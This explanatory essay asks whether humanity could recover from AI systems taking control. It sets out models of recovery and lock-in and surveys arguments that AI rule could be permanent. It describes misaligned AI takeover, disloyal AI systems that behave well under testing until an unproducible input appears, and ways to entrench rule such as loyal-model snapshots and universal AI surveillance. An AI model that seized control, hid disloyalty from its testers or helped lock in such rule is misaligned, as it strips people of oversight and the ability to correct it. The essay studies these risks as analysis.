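# Could humanity recover from a bad transition to advanced AI? Path dependence and reversibility

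## What counts as a bad transition, and what counts as recovery

In a bad transition to advanced AI, AI systems come to run the world, and people survive but lose control over their collective future. People then live in subordination, under decisions that they can neither make nor overturn. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether subordination would be permanent or could later give way to something better. Part of the disagreement is about facts, such as how stable an AI system's aims are. Part of it is about wording, because two people who both say that humanity could "recover" may mean quite different events.

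The AI in question is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI). Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2023) defines AGI as AI that can perform every task at least as well and at least as cheaply as any particular human. This standard is demanding because "every task" includes policing and soldiering, but it requires only roughly human ability. The paper leaves superintelligence aside because its arguments do not depend on it.

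In one hypothetical case, AI systems run the farms, hospitals, courts and police. Everybody has enough to eat and violence is rare. People can petition the systems, which often grant their requests, but no vote, strike or revolt can overrule the systems' decisions. After a century of this, nobody alive remembers human government. Could humanity still recover, and what would count as recovery?

### How people could lose control

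The case doesn't specify how AI came to rule. AI systems might have seized power because their makers failed to give them the intended aims. William MacAskill points out in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that after such a takeover the AI systems would probably go on building a civilisation of their own, whether or not people lived in it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises how the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes the things a takeover could do to people. AI systems may dominate people by actively exercising power over them, incapacitate them by undermining their power to get desirable things, or disenfranchise them by playing the key role in determining humanity's future. The century of AI rule just described involves clear disenfranchisement, some domination and little incapacitation.

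*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes people losing influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, without anyone seizing power or any AI system planning the result. In the harsher of two outcomes, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an ostensibly wealthy economy, for instance because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy. In the milder one, relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps through owning capital or receiving a basic income, but their share of economic influence shrinks. Output grows, and nearly all of it may eventually go to AI operations that serve no human purpose. The opening case could easily be relative disempowerment a few generations on, in which case nobody living in it could say exactly when people lost control.

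A third possibility is a dictatorship in which AI enforces the rule of one person, or of a close copy of that person, over nearly everyone else. Clare (2024), in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, says that outside competition, internal resistance and succession problems have cut past totalitarian regimes short. He argues that AI could help a regime overcome all three, and that it could manage succession by encoding the regime's ideology and objectives in a system that persists. He still rates the probability of a totalitarian regime lasting for millennia as low. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AGI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

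Extinction is the most extreme bad transition, because no humans would be left to regain control or live well. Intelligent life might still return. MacAskill guesses that if humans died out but most other mammals did not, another species would more likely than not eventually rebuild a civilisation. This possibility shows that human survival and the value of the long-run future are different matters, and "recovery" can refer to either.

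### What recovery could mean

People might regain control. They might come to live well without it. Or the long-run future might turn out valuable, whoever runs it.

Control is the hardest of these to define. Chin and colleagues define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals whose outcome is not already settled, and to achieve them reliably. Someone who gets everything he wants but cannot decide what to pursue meets only half of this definition. They add that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. In the opening case, parents may choose what their children learn and a town may choose where to put its bridge, but nobody can choose whether AI systems should keep ruling. Recovering control has to mean regaining it at that highest level. A fairly broad range of people also has to regain it, because a coup that replaced the AI systems with a human dictator would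 return control to one person and leave everyone else without it.

Recovery of welfare means that people come to live well and continue to, whether or not they rule. In the opening case, people already have food and safety, but these are only part of living well.

Recovery of long-run value includes value for every being whose life can go well or badly. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) argues that if AI replaced *Homo sapiens* as the dominant species, this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that the successors had what made humans special, namely intelligence and sentience (the capacity for experience and well-being). She also allows that the result might not be a catastrophe even if AI without sentience took over and humanity died out, as long as the AI went on to create large numbers of other beings with high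 welfare.

One of these can recover while another does not, as different endings to the century of AI rule show. Suppose the systems step down and people vote for the first time in living memory, but they vote badly, the farms fail, and factions fight over what the systems left behind. People have regained control, but their welfare has collapsed. Suppose instead that the systems stay in charge but give people education, worthwhile projects, freedom to travel, and everything else except the final say. Then people live well without control. If the systems meanwhile use the rest of the reachable universe for calculations that benefit nobody, the long-run future is still worth only a small fraction of what was possible. Or the systems might fill distant star systems with beings whose lives are excellent, while on Earth nothing changes except that the rations get smaller. An impartial observer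 could call that future splendid, even though the people on Earth have recovered neither control nor welfare.

Some people would not count a comfortable life under AI rule as a recovery. Kulveit and colleagues hold that relative disempowerment would be an enormous loss of human potential even if the quality of life never fell below its current level, because humanity could no longer direct economic resources toward its own goals. On Greaves's impartial standard, such a future could count as a recovery, depending on what else it contained.

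### Path dependence and lock-in

Whether subordination would last depends partly on how much early events determine later ones. An outcome is path-dependent if it depends on early events that could have gone otherwise. For example, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade in 1209 against the Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France. By MacAskill's account, it killed about 200,000 of them over twenty years, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe, too early to benefit when Europeans later learned to tolerate heretics. If the pope had been less determined, or a few sieges had ended differently, Catharism might have survived as an unbroken tradition to this day.

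On MacAskill's account, an early event matters to the very long run only if it is contingent, its effect lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan, and it changes how valuable we should expect the future to be. The end of Catharism was contingent, but its effect has lasted only seven centuries so far, a short time compared with the millions of years civilisation might have. Nobody can say whether the world will be better or worse in the long run without Cathars.

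Lock-in is a stronger notion, with two rival definitions. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines it as the point when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman instead say that a feature of the world becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and a much smaller set of outcomes has any real probability afterwards.

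They define uncertainty from the viewpoint of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations and still treats things like the weather as chance, rather than that of the people living through the event. Lock-in can therefore happen without anybody noticing. It can also be unintended. In one of their examples, independent groups send colonising expeditions into space in different directions, after which no one can ever again coordinate everyone.

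They reject Ord's definition because "impossible to change" makes sense only once one has said for whom it is impossible and what options that party has. If a being was built to disprefer certain changes, it is hard to say whether it is unable to give up power or just never chooses to. MacAskill objects more bluntly that those in power could change their views and alter society but won't, and he regards this as one of the central kinds of case that "lock-in" should cover. In the opening case, the AI systems could hand back the government tomorrow, but if they are practically certain never to do so, that ability doesn't help the people under them. It is doubtful whether this is lock-in under Ord's definition, but under the other definition it plainly is, and it happened when the chance of any way out fell close to zero.

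Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most concerned with global value lock-in, which they argue AGI would make feasible. After such a lock-in, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than before and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside that set. They include lock-in that lasts millions of years rather than forever, if it substantially affects how valuable the long-run future is.

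They admit that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze somebody's first guess about the good society from the settled view of people who have reflected for a long time and remain open to changing their minds. MacAskill notes that there is no sharp line for "notable" uncertainty or a "significant" reduction in it, so lock-in is basically a large amount of predictable path dependence. The narrowing can also be for the better, so an event that made the return of human control nearly certain would count as lock-in too. This is still the better of the two definitions for thinking about recovery, because subordinate people have more reason to care how likely they are to get out than whether somebody has the power to let them out.

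### Existential catastrophe and the test of permanence

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the concept of existential risk, defines an existential catastrophe as either the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. Ord defines it as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves treats the two definitions as essentially equivalent, because Ord uses "humanity" to mean something as broad as intelligent life that originated on Earth. Ord divides existential catastrophes into extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but has little or no value.

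Such a dystopia could exist without anyone in it hating it. According to an EA Forum entry on the subject, Ord divides dystopias further by whether none, some or most of the actors living under them want them. MacAskill expects citizens of a dictatorship after AGI would probably endorse their leader, because their rulers would have designed them to.

Bostrom and Ord both intend "existential catastrophe" to mean something permanent, so even enormous suffering doesn't qualify if the world later recovers. Greaves imagines a powerful sadist who, in this century, creates an astronomical number of people and tortures them throughout their lives. The victims leave no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 the world returns to normal. The harm might be as great as that of human extinction, but under that definition it would not be an existential catastrophe. Permanent subordination could be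 one, even if it were mild and comfortable.

Defining an existential catastrophe as a permanent loss makes it hard to classify cases where recovery is unlikely but possible. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) consider a totalitarian regime that takes control of the earth and leaves only a slight chance that humanity will ever escape. It seems wrong to deny that this is an existential catastrophe, because people have the same reasons to prevent it as to prevent other existential catastrophes. But if humanity does escape, the loss was not permanent. They therefore propose that an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, meaning the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. Escaping the regime would then be an "existential eucatastrophe", an event after which there is much more expected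 value than before. If the chance of escape later disappears, that is a second catastrophe.

Greaves makes the proposal more exact. Let E be the expected value of the future as things stand, E(C) its expected value if an event C happens, and E(X) its expected value if humanity goes painlessly extinct at once. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X)),

where α is some large fraction. She suggests 90%, and thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

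Whether a bad transition counts as an existential catastrophe depends heavily on the chance of recovery, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the future as it stands is worth 100, immediate extinction 0 and permanent subordination 5, and that a successful escape restores the full 100. If the chance of escape is q, a bad transition leaves an expected value of 5 + 95q. Greaves describes a dictatorship with a "narrow escape hatch", where the chance of escape is about 1%. That chance gives an expected value of 5.95, a loss of about 94%, which is an existential catastrophe whether the threshold α is a 90% loss or a 50% loss. With α at 90%, the transition no longer counts as an existential catastrophe once the chance of escape reaches about 5%. With α at 50%, the chance has to reach about 47%. So two people who agree about every consequence of AI rule may still disagree about whether it is an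 existential catastrophe, because they set α differently.

The figure of 5 matters as much as the chance of escape. Someone who thinks a civilisation of AI systems would be worth 60, even if people never regained control of it, will not count the transition as an existential catastrophe under either threshold, however small q is.

People may not know what their chance of escape is. In another of Greaves's cases, a dictatorship takes over the world and powerful AI makes its rule permanent, but only the inner circle knows this. A resistance movement forms, and its members keep hoping to win, which is rational given their evidence. Greaves would place the catastrophe at the takeover, not at the later moment when people discover that they cannot win, because she counts what an event would cause and not what it would merely reveal. People a hundred years into AI rule might likewise have no way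 out and not know it, or they might have one that nobody has tried yet.

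## How the chance of recovery depends on time

Whether people can still escape AI rule after a hundred years depends on how their chances changed over that time. A simple model with two rates makes this easier to think about. The recovery rate is the chance per year that subordination ends in recovery, given that it has lasted until then. The closing rate is the chance per year that subordination becomes permanent, given that it has not yet. Nobody has measured either rate, so any figures are only illustrative. The examples are about regaining control, but the same formulas apply to welfare and long-run value, each with its own rates.

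### Two rates

Suppose people have a constant 1% chance each year of regaining control, and nothing can take that chance away. The probability that they have still not recovered by year t is exp(−rt), where r is the recovery rate. At 1% a year, this is 37% after a century and less than 1% after five centuries, and it goes to zero as t grows. At 0.1% a year, the average wait is 1,000 years instead of 100, but people still eventually regain control. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) explains, in a summary of survival analysis (the statistics of how long things last), that exp(−rt) is the only survival curve without memory, which means that a century of failure doesn't change the chance of recovery in the next century. Anyone who thinks AI rule would be permanent must therefore believe that the recovery rate is zero or falls over time.

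Suppose the recovery rate starts at r₀ and decays exponentially at a rate k, perhaps because people forget how to run things. The chance of never recovering depends on the recovery rate summed over all future years. This sum is r₀/k, rather than infinite as it would be for a constant rate, so the chance of never recovering is exp(−r₀/k). With r₀ and k both at 5% a year, that chance is 37%. The recovery rate halves about every 14 years, and about 95% of people's total chance of regaining control falls in the first fifty years. If the rate decays at 1% a year instead, the chance of never recovering is only 0.7%.

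Subordination can also be certain to end even if the chance of recovery falls every year. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), which is about how long detectable signs of alien technology might last, uses the observation that the older a technology is, the longer it can be expected to survive. If expected remaining life is proportional to age, the chance of survival follows a power law. For example, suppose a regime that has lasted a hundred years has an expected hundred years left, and one that has lasted a thousand has an expected thousand left. Its yearly chance of ending is then 2 divided by its age in years, which is 2% after a century and 0.2% after a millennium. Only 1% of regimes that reach their hundredth year also reach their thousandth, and all of them eventually end.

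The third version of the model adds an event that ends all chance of recovery, such as AI systems completing a police force that nobody can evade. If the recovery rate r and the closing rate c are both constant, recovery comes first with probability r/(r + c). With a recovery rate of 1% a year and a closing rate of 3% a year, people have a 25% chance of ever regaining control, and the average wait until one of the two events happens is 25 years. Doubling the recovery rate or halving the closing rate raises their chance to 40%. Halving both rates leaves the chance at 25% and doubles the average wait to 50 years.

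People living under AI rule may not be able to tell whether recovery is still possible, but the longer they go without regaining control, the more evidence they have that it is not. At these rates, if they have not regained control after fifty years, the chance that recovery is still possible is about 17%. After a hundred years, it is about 2%.

In a related argument, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say in their paper for Forethought that a society with some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will almost certainly enter one eventually. Lasting recovery and permanent subordination are both stable states, so the argument implies that one of them will come, but not which. They add that if stable states ever became permanently unlikely, this would suggest that some stabilisation had already happened. Anyone who sets the closing rate at zero and expects recovery to come with time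 therefore has to explain what would stop every later ruler from closing the way out.

The main views about AI rule can all be described using these rates. Someone who thinks AI rule would be permanent believes the recovery rate is almost zero from the start, or far below the closing rate. Someone who thinks people could not undo a gradual loss of influence may accept that they have a fair chance of recovery early on, but expects that chance to fall quickly. Those who expect human values and institutions to outlast AI rule think the recovery rate doesn't fall much and the closing rate stays low. Someone who thinks a good future doesn't need human control can accept a recovery rate of zero for control, because they care about the rate for welfare or long-run value.

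### Lock-in escape velocity

Rulers might also make their position permanent gradually, rather than through a single event. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the leaders of a new world government can very probably stay in power for ten years. They use that time to make another twenty years very likely, then use the twenty to secure forty, and so on. They might also entrench more over time, at first securing only their own position and later making particular laws permanent.

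The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone has the means to hold power indefinitely. MacAskill thinks the founders of the United States may even have passed it already. They wrote some of their liberal values into the constitution, which helped those values survive, in modified form, for more than two centuries. If the United States is first to build superintelligence, and AGI-run institutions then enforce those values, the founders will have shaped the very long-term future.

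Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe the same process and give reasons it would be easier than locking everything in at once. The rulers don't have to do all the work of securing stability at the start, have all the technology for it, or know exactly what they want to preserve. There may then be no single moment when lock-in happens, in which case a steadily falling recovery rate describes the process better than a closing rate.

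Whether the rulers' hold on power becomes permanent depends on how their risk of losing it changes from one stage to the next. Suppose the first stage lasts ten years and each later stage lasts twice as long as the one before, so that twenty stages take about 10.5 million years. If the rulers have a 10% chance of losing power at every stage, their chance of surviving all twenty is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. Their yearly risk falls from about 1% in the first stage to about one in 50 million in the twentieth, but the stages lengthen at the same rate, so the risk per stage stays the same. If the stages continue forever at this 10% risk, the rulers are certain to lose power eventually. That may be little comfort to the people under them, because the rulers still have a 48% chance of lasting seven stages, or about 1,300 years, and a 6% chance of lasting 1.3 billion years.

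If instead the chance of failure halves at each stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the rulers' chance of survival falls to 82% after four stages, or 150 years, and then levels off near 81%. So longer terms alone are not enough for permanence. The risk per term also has to fall fast enough that the risks of all future terms add up to a finite sum. MacAskill describes each new term as "very likely", which fits either pattern. His conclusion needs a further reason to think that rulers would get better at removing threats faster than longer terms exposed them to new ones, and AI might provide one.

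Even if rulers fall, other rulers may replace them, so people may not regain control. The 88% chance that the first set of rulers falls within 10.5 million years is therefore only an upper limit on the chance that people take control back from them directly. But people who regain some control could use the same method, and a shaky first decade of restored self-government might be enough to secure a second. MacAskill's forum post *bootstrapping to viatopia* pairs lock-in escape velocity with a hopeful counterpart, in which small steps towards reflection and cooperation make further steps possible.

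### When later events cancel early ones

The model so far leaves out what would have happened if people had never lost control. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Christian Tarsney, 2023) offers a model that includes this. Tarsney uses it to test whether anyone today can predictably improve the far future, which Tarsney takes to begin a thousand years from now. In the model, someone acts to make the world more likely to be in a good state when that period begins. Later, an event may put the world into the good state or take it out, regardless of its previous state. Tarsney calls these "exogenous nullifying events" because after the first one, the world's starting state no longer matters. In Tarsney's main example, the good state is the existence of an intelligent civilisation. A self-destructive war could end that state, and the evolution of another intelligent species could restore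 it.

In the simpler version of the model, civilisation stays on Earth and does not grow. The expected value of the action is then

p × v × ∫ e^(−nt) dt,

where p is how much the action raises the probability of the good state, v is how much better the good state is per year, and n is the combined yearly rate of nullifying events in both directions. The integral runs from the start of the far future to the time when life becomes impossible. If that time is very distant, the integral is close to 1/n, so the initial difference is worth about 1/n years of the good state.

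For AI rule, the good state is one in which people control their collective future. Regaining control cancels the effect of a bad transition, and so does a later bad transition that would have happened even if people had avoided the first. If each has a 1% chance of happening each year, n is 2%, and avoiding the first transition gains people only about fifty years of control on average. A permanent bad state causes an enormous loss only if the good state it replaced would also have lasted. Suppose AI rule never ends once established, but a world that escapes it today still has a 1% chance each year of falling under it later. Avoiding it today then gains about a hundred years of control on average.

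Tarsney finds that the result depends heavily on n, the hardest quantity in the model to estimate. With deliberately pessimistic assumptions about everything else, Tarsney compares spending a million dollars on reducing existential risk with spending it on public health in poor countries. If civilisation stays on Earth, reducing existential risk does more good only if n is below about 1.2 in 100 million a year. If civilisation spreads through space, its value grows roughly with the cube of time, and n only has to be below about 1.35 in 10,000 a year. In parts of the space version, cutting n by a factor of ten makes reducing existential risk about ten thousand times as valuable, because the difference it makes lasts into a period when civilisation has far more value.

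Tarsney also suggests that n is probably higher for changes to institutions and values than for extinction, since later generations can more easily undo such changes, or make them even if earlier attempts failed. AI rule is also an institution, so anyone who thinks it would be permanent has to explain why it would be as hard to undo as extinction, rather than only as hard as an unusually bad constitution.

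Tarsney acknowledges that the constant recovery rate is a simplification. Even if the rate is constant, people who don't know what it is have good reason to become more pessimistic the longer they go without recovering. Suppose they think it equally likely that the rate is 1% a year or 0.01%. At first their best estimate is the average, about 0.5%. After five hundred years without recovery, the 1% rate is very unlikely, and their estimate falls to about 0.017%.

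Even after the opportunity to recover has passed, a small chance of change may remain. Tarsney counts the arrival of an alien civilisation as a possible nullifying event, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think aliens are what would most likely disrupt a lock-in that would otherwise last billions of years. "Permanent" may then mean only that the recovery rate is too small to matter over the period in question. The arrival of aliens also would not necessarily give people control again.

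### Delay and permanent loss

If the future is long enough, whether subordination ever ends matters much more than how long it lasts. Ten thousand years of AI rule would be longer than all of recorded history, but only 1/100,000 of a billion years. If people then recovered fully, and if every year is worth the same except that years of subordination are worth nothing, they would have lost 1/100,000 of the value possible in a billion-year future. A 1-in-100,000 chance of permanent subordination would have the same expected loss.

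Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, makes this argument about the settlement of space. At first his figures seem to show that delay is a disaster. He estimates that the nearby galaxies of the Virgo Supercluster could support so many simulated human lives that each century of delay in settling them loses about 10³⁸, or about 10²⁹ every second. Even if only biological humans count, the loss is more than ten trillion lives a second. This seems to be a reason to develop technology as fast as possible. But galaxies last for billions of years, while our actions could realistically change the date of settlement by only years or decades. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. (Many later writers use his title phrase for failed or flawed expansion instead of delay, as the EA Forum entry *Astronomical waste*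 points out.)

The two-rate model gives a similar result. With a recovery rate of 1% a year and a closing rate of 3% a year, people regain control in a quarter of cases, after an average wait of 25 years. In the rest, they never regain it and lose the whole remaining future. If that future would last a billion years, the expected loss is about six years from waiting and 750 million years from never regaining control. Raising the chance of recovery from 25% to 26% would reduce the expected loss by about 10 million years.

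Much of this depends on the assumption that the future lasts a billion years. Suppose instead that civilisation has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of being ended by some catastrophe, whoever rules it. The future then lasts 10,000 years on average, and an extra percentage point of risk of permanent loss is only about as bad as a century's delay. The calculation also gives years of subordination zero value. If those years are full of suffering, a long delay is worse than the loss of the good years it displaces.

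A more basic objection is that the people who live through the delay bear all of its harm. Ten thousand years is about 400 generations. Someone born in the second generation lives and dies under AI rule, and a recovery in the four-hundredth, however good, does nothing for her. The small percentage comes from adding her life to those of people who may exist millions of years later, and she could reasonably say that their good fortune does not compensate her.

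This objection has force under a "person-affecting" version of utilitarianism that Bostrom discusses. On this view, our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or who will exist, and failing to create additional happy people is not in itself a loss. He argues that if nobody alive today will live to benefit from space settlement, someone with this view should regard existential risk as very important but not overriding. If some people alive today might live that long, the risk becomes much more important, but so does speed, because the benefits have to arrive while those people are still alive. The same reasoning would apply to recovery from AI rule.

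In the two-rate model, the ratio of the two rates matters most for humanity's long-term future, but their size also matters to the people living under AI rule. With the earlier rates of 1% and 3%, someone who lives for eighty years after the transition has a 24% chance of seeing people regain control. If both rates are ten times lower, humanity's chance of ever regaining control is still 25%, but that person's chance of seeing it happen falls to 7%.

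## The case that AI rule would be permanent

Most arguments that AI rule would be permanent start from a single power without rivals. Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, whose powers include preventing any internal or external threat to its supremacy. A world government or a single AI system could be a singleton. Bostrom argues that the first superintelligent AI might get far enough ahead of everyone else to become one. Its aims would determine what happened afterwards, because nobody could stop it.

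Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reach a bleaker conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers train AI systems rather than designing them piece by piece, so a system can end up with preferences that nobody chose. A superintelligent system with such preferences would have other uses for the matter and energy that people live on, and a reason to stop people from building a rival. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to kill everyone, leaving no one to recover. But part of their argument also applies to an AI that let people live. Engineers normally learn by failing and trying again. If the first AI able to take over is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers did not intend, people would lose the power to try again.

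Neither argument explains in much detail how a ruler could keep the same aims for a million years. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), Holden Karnofsky suggested that a digital society could keep several copies of anything important and use them to roll back any change, which might keep it stable for billions of years. He called his own earlier treatment "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman go through the steps much more carefully in their paper for Forethought. They argue that AGI would make it feasible to build an institution in which AI systems do the essential work, including enforcement, in the service of fixed aims. These could be almost anything, such as holding democratic elections, revering a particular religion, or doing whatever some group of people would have wanted. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set one up and let it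 defend itself, they argue, it could pursue its aims for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

### Why past regimes fell

No government has lasted anywhere near a million years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that one still could, because AGI could remove the reasons that governments have fallen. They discuss foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology, and internal rebellion.

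A world government would have no foreigners to invade it or make it look bad by comparison. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years, when Germany lost the Second World War. Foreigners can also unsettle a regime without invading it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier.

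Human rulers also die, and their successors may want something else. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. AI systems do not age, and accidents or assassins are unlikely to destroy a system with copies in many places. However, ageing may matter less than Caplan thinks. The paper cites a then-unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which indicates that without ageing the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer.

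New technology can change which values are dominant. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. These upheavals would stop at technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has invented every major technology. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant power could be safe from them much earlier. If it can make as many loyal AI workers as it likes, no invention is likely to let a powerless faction overtake it.

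A rebellion can succeed because soldiers and police join it or stand aside, or because the rebels beat them. AI soldiers that shared the regime's aims would not join a rebellion or stand aside, and with enough of them the regime would not lose a fight. A general strike would achieve nothing because the regime wouldn't need human workers.

This argument weakens the evidence from history, but a permanent regime would have to be safe from every cause of collapse at once. If each of the four causes gave a regime a 1% chance of falling each year, removing three of them would raise its expected life only from 25 years to 100. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say their list is not exhaustive, so an institution that had dealt with all four might still fall to something else. The rest of their argument is about how such an institution could make the remaining risk very small.

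### Storing aims without error

An institution can keep its aims only if it has a record of them, and a written record is incomplete. People today can read the Bible, but they cannot ask the people who wrote it what they would have thought about technologies invented since. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose storing aims in whole minds instead. If scientists learn to emulate human brains on computers, an institution could store its founders' minds. Otherwise it could store an AGI that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders. When a new dilemma arose, the institution would start up the stored mind, explain the situation and ask for a judgment.

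The stored mind must not decay, and digital copying makes decay surprisingly easy to prevent. In an EA Forum discussion of the paper, Finnveden calculated how many copies would keep a petabyte of data intact for a billion years. He started from an error rate for ordinary computer memory, at which each bit (a single 0 or 1) has about a 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of flipping on a given day. Over a billion years, or about 365 billion days, an unprotected bit has only a 0.4% chance of never flipping.

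Now suppose the computer stores each bit three times, and once a day resets all three copies to whatever the majority show. An error becomes permanent only if two copies flip on the same day. The daily chance of that is about

3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)² ≈ 7 × 10⁻²²,

which adds up to about 2.5 in 10 billion over a billion years. That would be plenty for one bit, but a petabyte has 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, so roughly two million of them would still go wrong. With five copies, three have to flip on the same day, and the whole petabyte has about a 99.99% chance of surviving without a single error.

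Voting among bits doesn't protect the data if an earthquake destroys the computer. Finnveden therefore proposes storing the data at five sites around the world, and assumes that each site has a 0.1% chance of losing its data on any given day and that someone replaces a lost copy within a day. Under these assumptions, the chance that at least one site has the data at all times for a billion years is about 99.96%. Storing five copies of each bit at each site takes 25 petabytes in total. Another participant asked whether this would put a civilisation at a disadvantage against less careful rivals. Finnveden answered that it would take few resources if only a few crucial files needed it, such as the minds of a few decision-makers.

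These tiny probabilities come from multiplying the chances of separate failures, which is valid only if the failures are independent. If there is also a one-in-a-billion chance each year that some common cause destroys all five sites together, the data's chance of lasting a billion years falls to about 37%, and adding more copies at the same sites doesn't help. So people under AI rule can't realistically hope for random errors to end it, but they might realistically hope for a rare event that affects every copy.

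### Keeping the rulers to those aims

A perfect record of an institution's aims does not guarantee that the AI systems will go on following them. Error correction ensures that a computer runs its program correctly, but an AI system's aims could change even then. To act competently, the system has to learn new facts and adjust its habits of thought. If its aims are spread through its reasoning, as human values seem to be, this learning might change them. Storing the aims safely would be enough if they sat in a separate file that learning never changed, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman don't assume that AGI will work that way.

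Instead, they suggest ways for an institution to stay on course even if individual systems drift. It could often restart systems from an earlier, well-tested version. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes an extreme form of this, in which a regime keeps a snapshot of one perfectly loyal model and continually replaces its whole AI workforce with fresh copies. Constant restarts would make workers useless in jobs that need long experience, so in those jobs less experienced copies could supervise the experienced ones. For example, an AI engineer might spend years on a design while copies of its earlier version approved each step.

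For important decisions, the institution could start up many copies of the original mind, give each the evidence in a different order, and have them discuss it and vote. This works well against random mistakes. If each of nine copies has an independent 10% chance of misjudging a case, the majority is wrong less than 0.1% of the time. But voting doesn't correct a flaw in reasoning that all the copies share.

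The programmer Wei Dai raised this problem in the EA Forum discussion. In his example, a civilisation has the fixed aim of creating as much pleasure as possible, and one of its AI systems finds a seemingly convincing argument for a design that produces pleasure twice as efficiently. The argument exploits a flaw that every AI in the civilisation shares, and the new design produces something else. Finnveden largely agreed that any civilisation that keeps thinking about its values has this problem, although he guessed that a competent and open-minded one would probably get things right in the end. He suggested that a civilisation that cared only about stability could ban philosophy, give most AI systems narrow jobs, and let a few work on engineering, though he said this "seems like a bad idea". Wei Dai doubted that such a ban could work, since new technology often raises philosophical questions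 about how to use it safely.

The institution also has to check whether its AI systems are loyal. It could test them in simulated crises, but a disloyal system might behave well until it saw an input the testers could not produce, such as the prime factors of an enormous number. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore want supervisors to watch the system whenever such an input appears, and to use tools that reveal its reasoning. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could eventually build AGI that is transparent enough.

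There is good reason to expect a dominant institution to find aligning its AI easier than developers do today. It doesn't need superhuman AI, and it can ban any AI that would outcompete its own. It can therefore use slow, expensive methods that would ruin a company in a race. It could even give up technological progress, so that its AI systems rarely encountered new situations.

### Holding off rivals and disasters

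The institution also has to withstand people who want to end it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that it starts with uncontested military and economic dominance. It could even assign every person an AI guard, as capable as a human, to watch them at all times. They estimate that renting enough computing power to roughly match a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, constant surveillance would cost about $88,000 a year per person, or about $700 trillion for eight billion people, around seven times the world's annual output at the time. But the price of computing has historically fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade. After a hundredfold fall, watching everyone would cost about $7 trillion a year, and the world economy might by then be far larger than it is today.

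They doubt that an institution would need to go this far. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons that could destroy it everywhere at once, building up a rival power, or leaving for parts of space it did not control. People could otherwise say and think what they liked, because dissidents could not sway truly loyal AI police. Their main uncertainty is about cybersecurity. A hack might do worldwide damage in a world with highly centralised power even if it could not in a less centralised one.

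Natural disasters would be less dangerous to AI rulers than to people. AI systems cannot catch biological diseases. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten humanity mainly because they can fill the air with dust and kill crops, but an AI civilisation could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust cleared. The Earth will become uninhabitable for complex life in one or two billion years, which would give AI systems ample time to spread to other stars.

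None of this would force the institution to ignore its people. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that it could prevent revolutions and still let people change the system by voting. A stable institution could be built to protect people's ability to regain control as easily as to block it. Whether they could regain control therefore depends on the aims the institution enforces, not on how strongly it enforces them.

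### Further ways to hold on to power

MacAskill adds several mechanisms that do not require an AI constitution or a world government. The simplest is immortality. If medicine could stop ageing, or people could upload their minds, those who held power when AGI arrived could hold it indefinitely. They would also have more to gain from entrenching themselves, since they would live to enjoy the results.

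Rulers who chose to die could design their successors instead. MacAskill expects that most future beings will be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and that parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. He mentions Max Planck's suggestion that science advances because old scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, a generation that made its children agree with it could end that progress even without a dictator.

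People might also make their own beliefs permanent. A religious zealot could make himself unable to doubt his faith, or a party loyalist could make her loyalty irrevocable. Some changes would include a desire to keep them, such as a wish to obey a certain teacher and to go on having that wish. If people under AI rule changed themselves to be content with it, they might refuse even an offer to restore their control.

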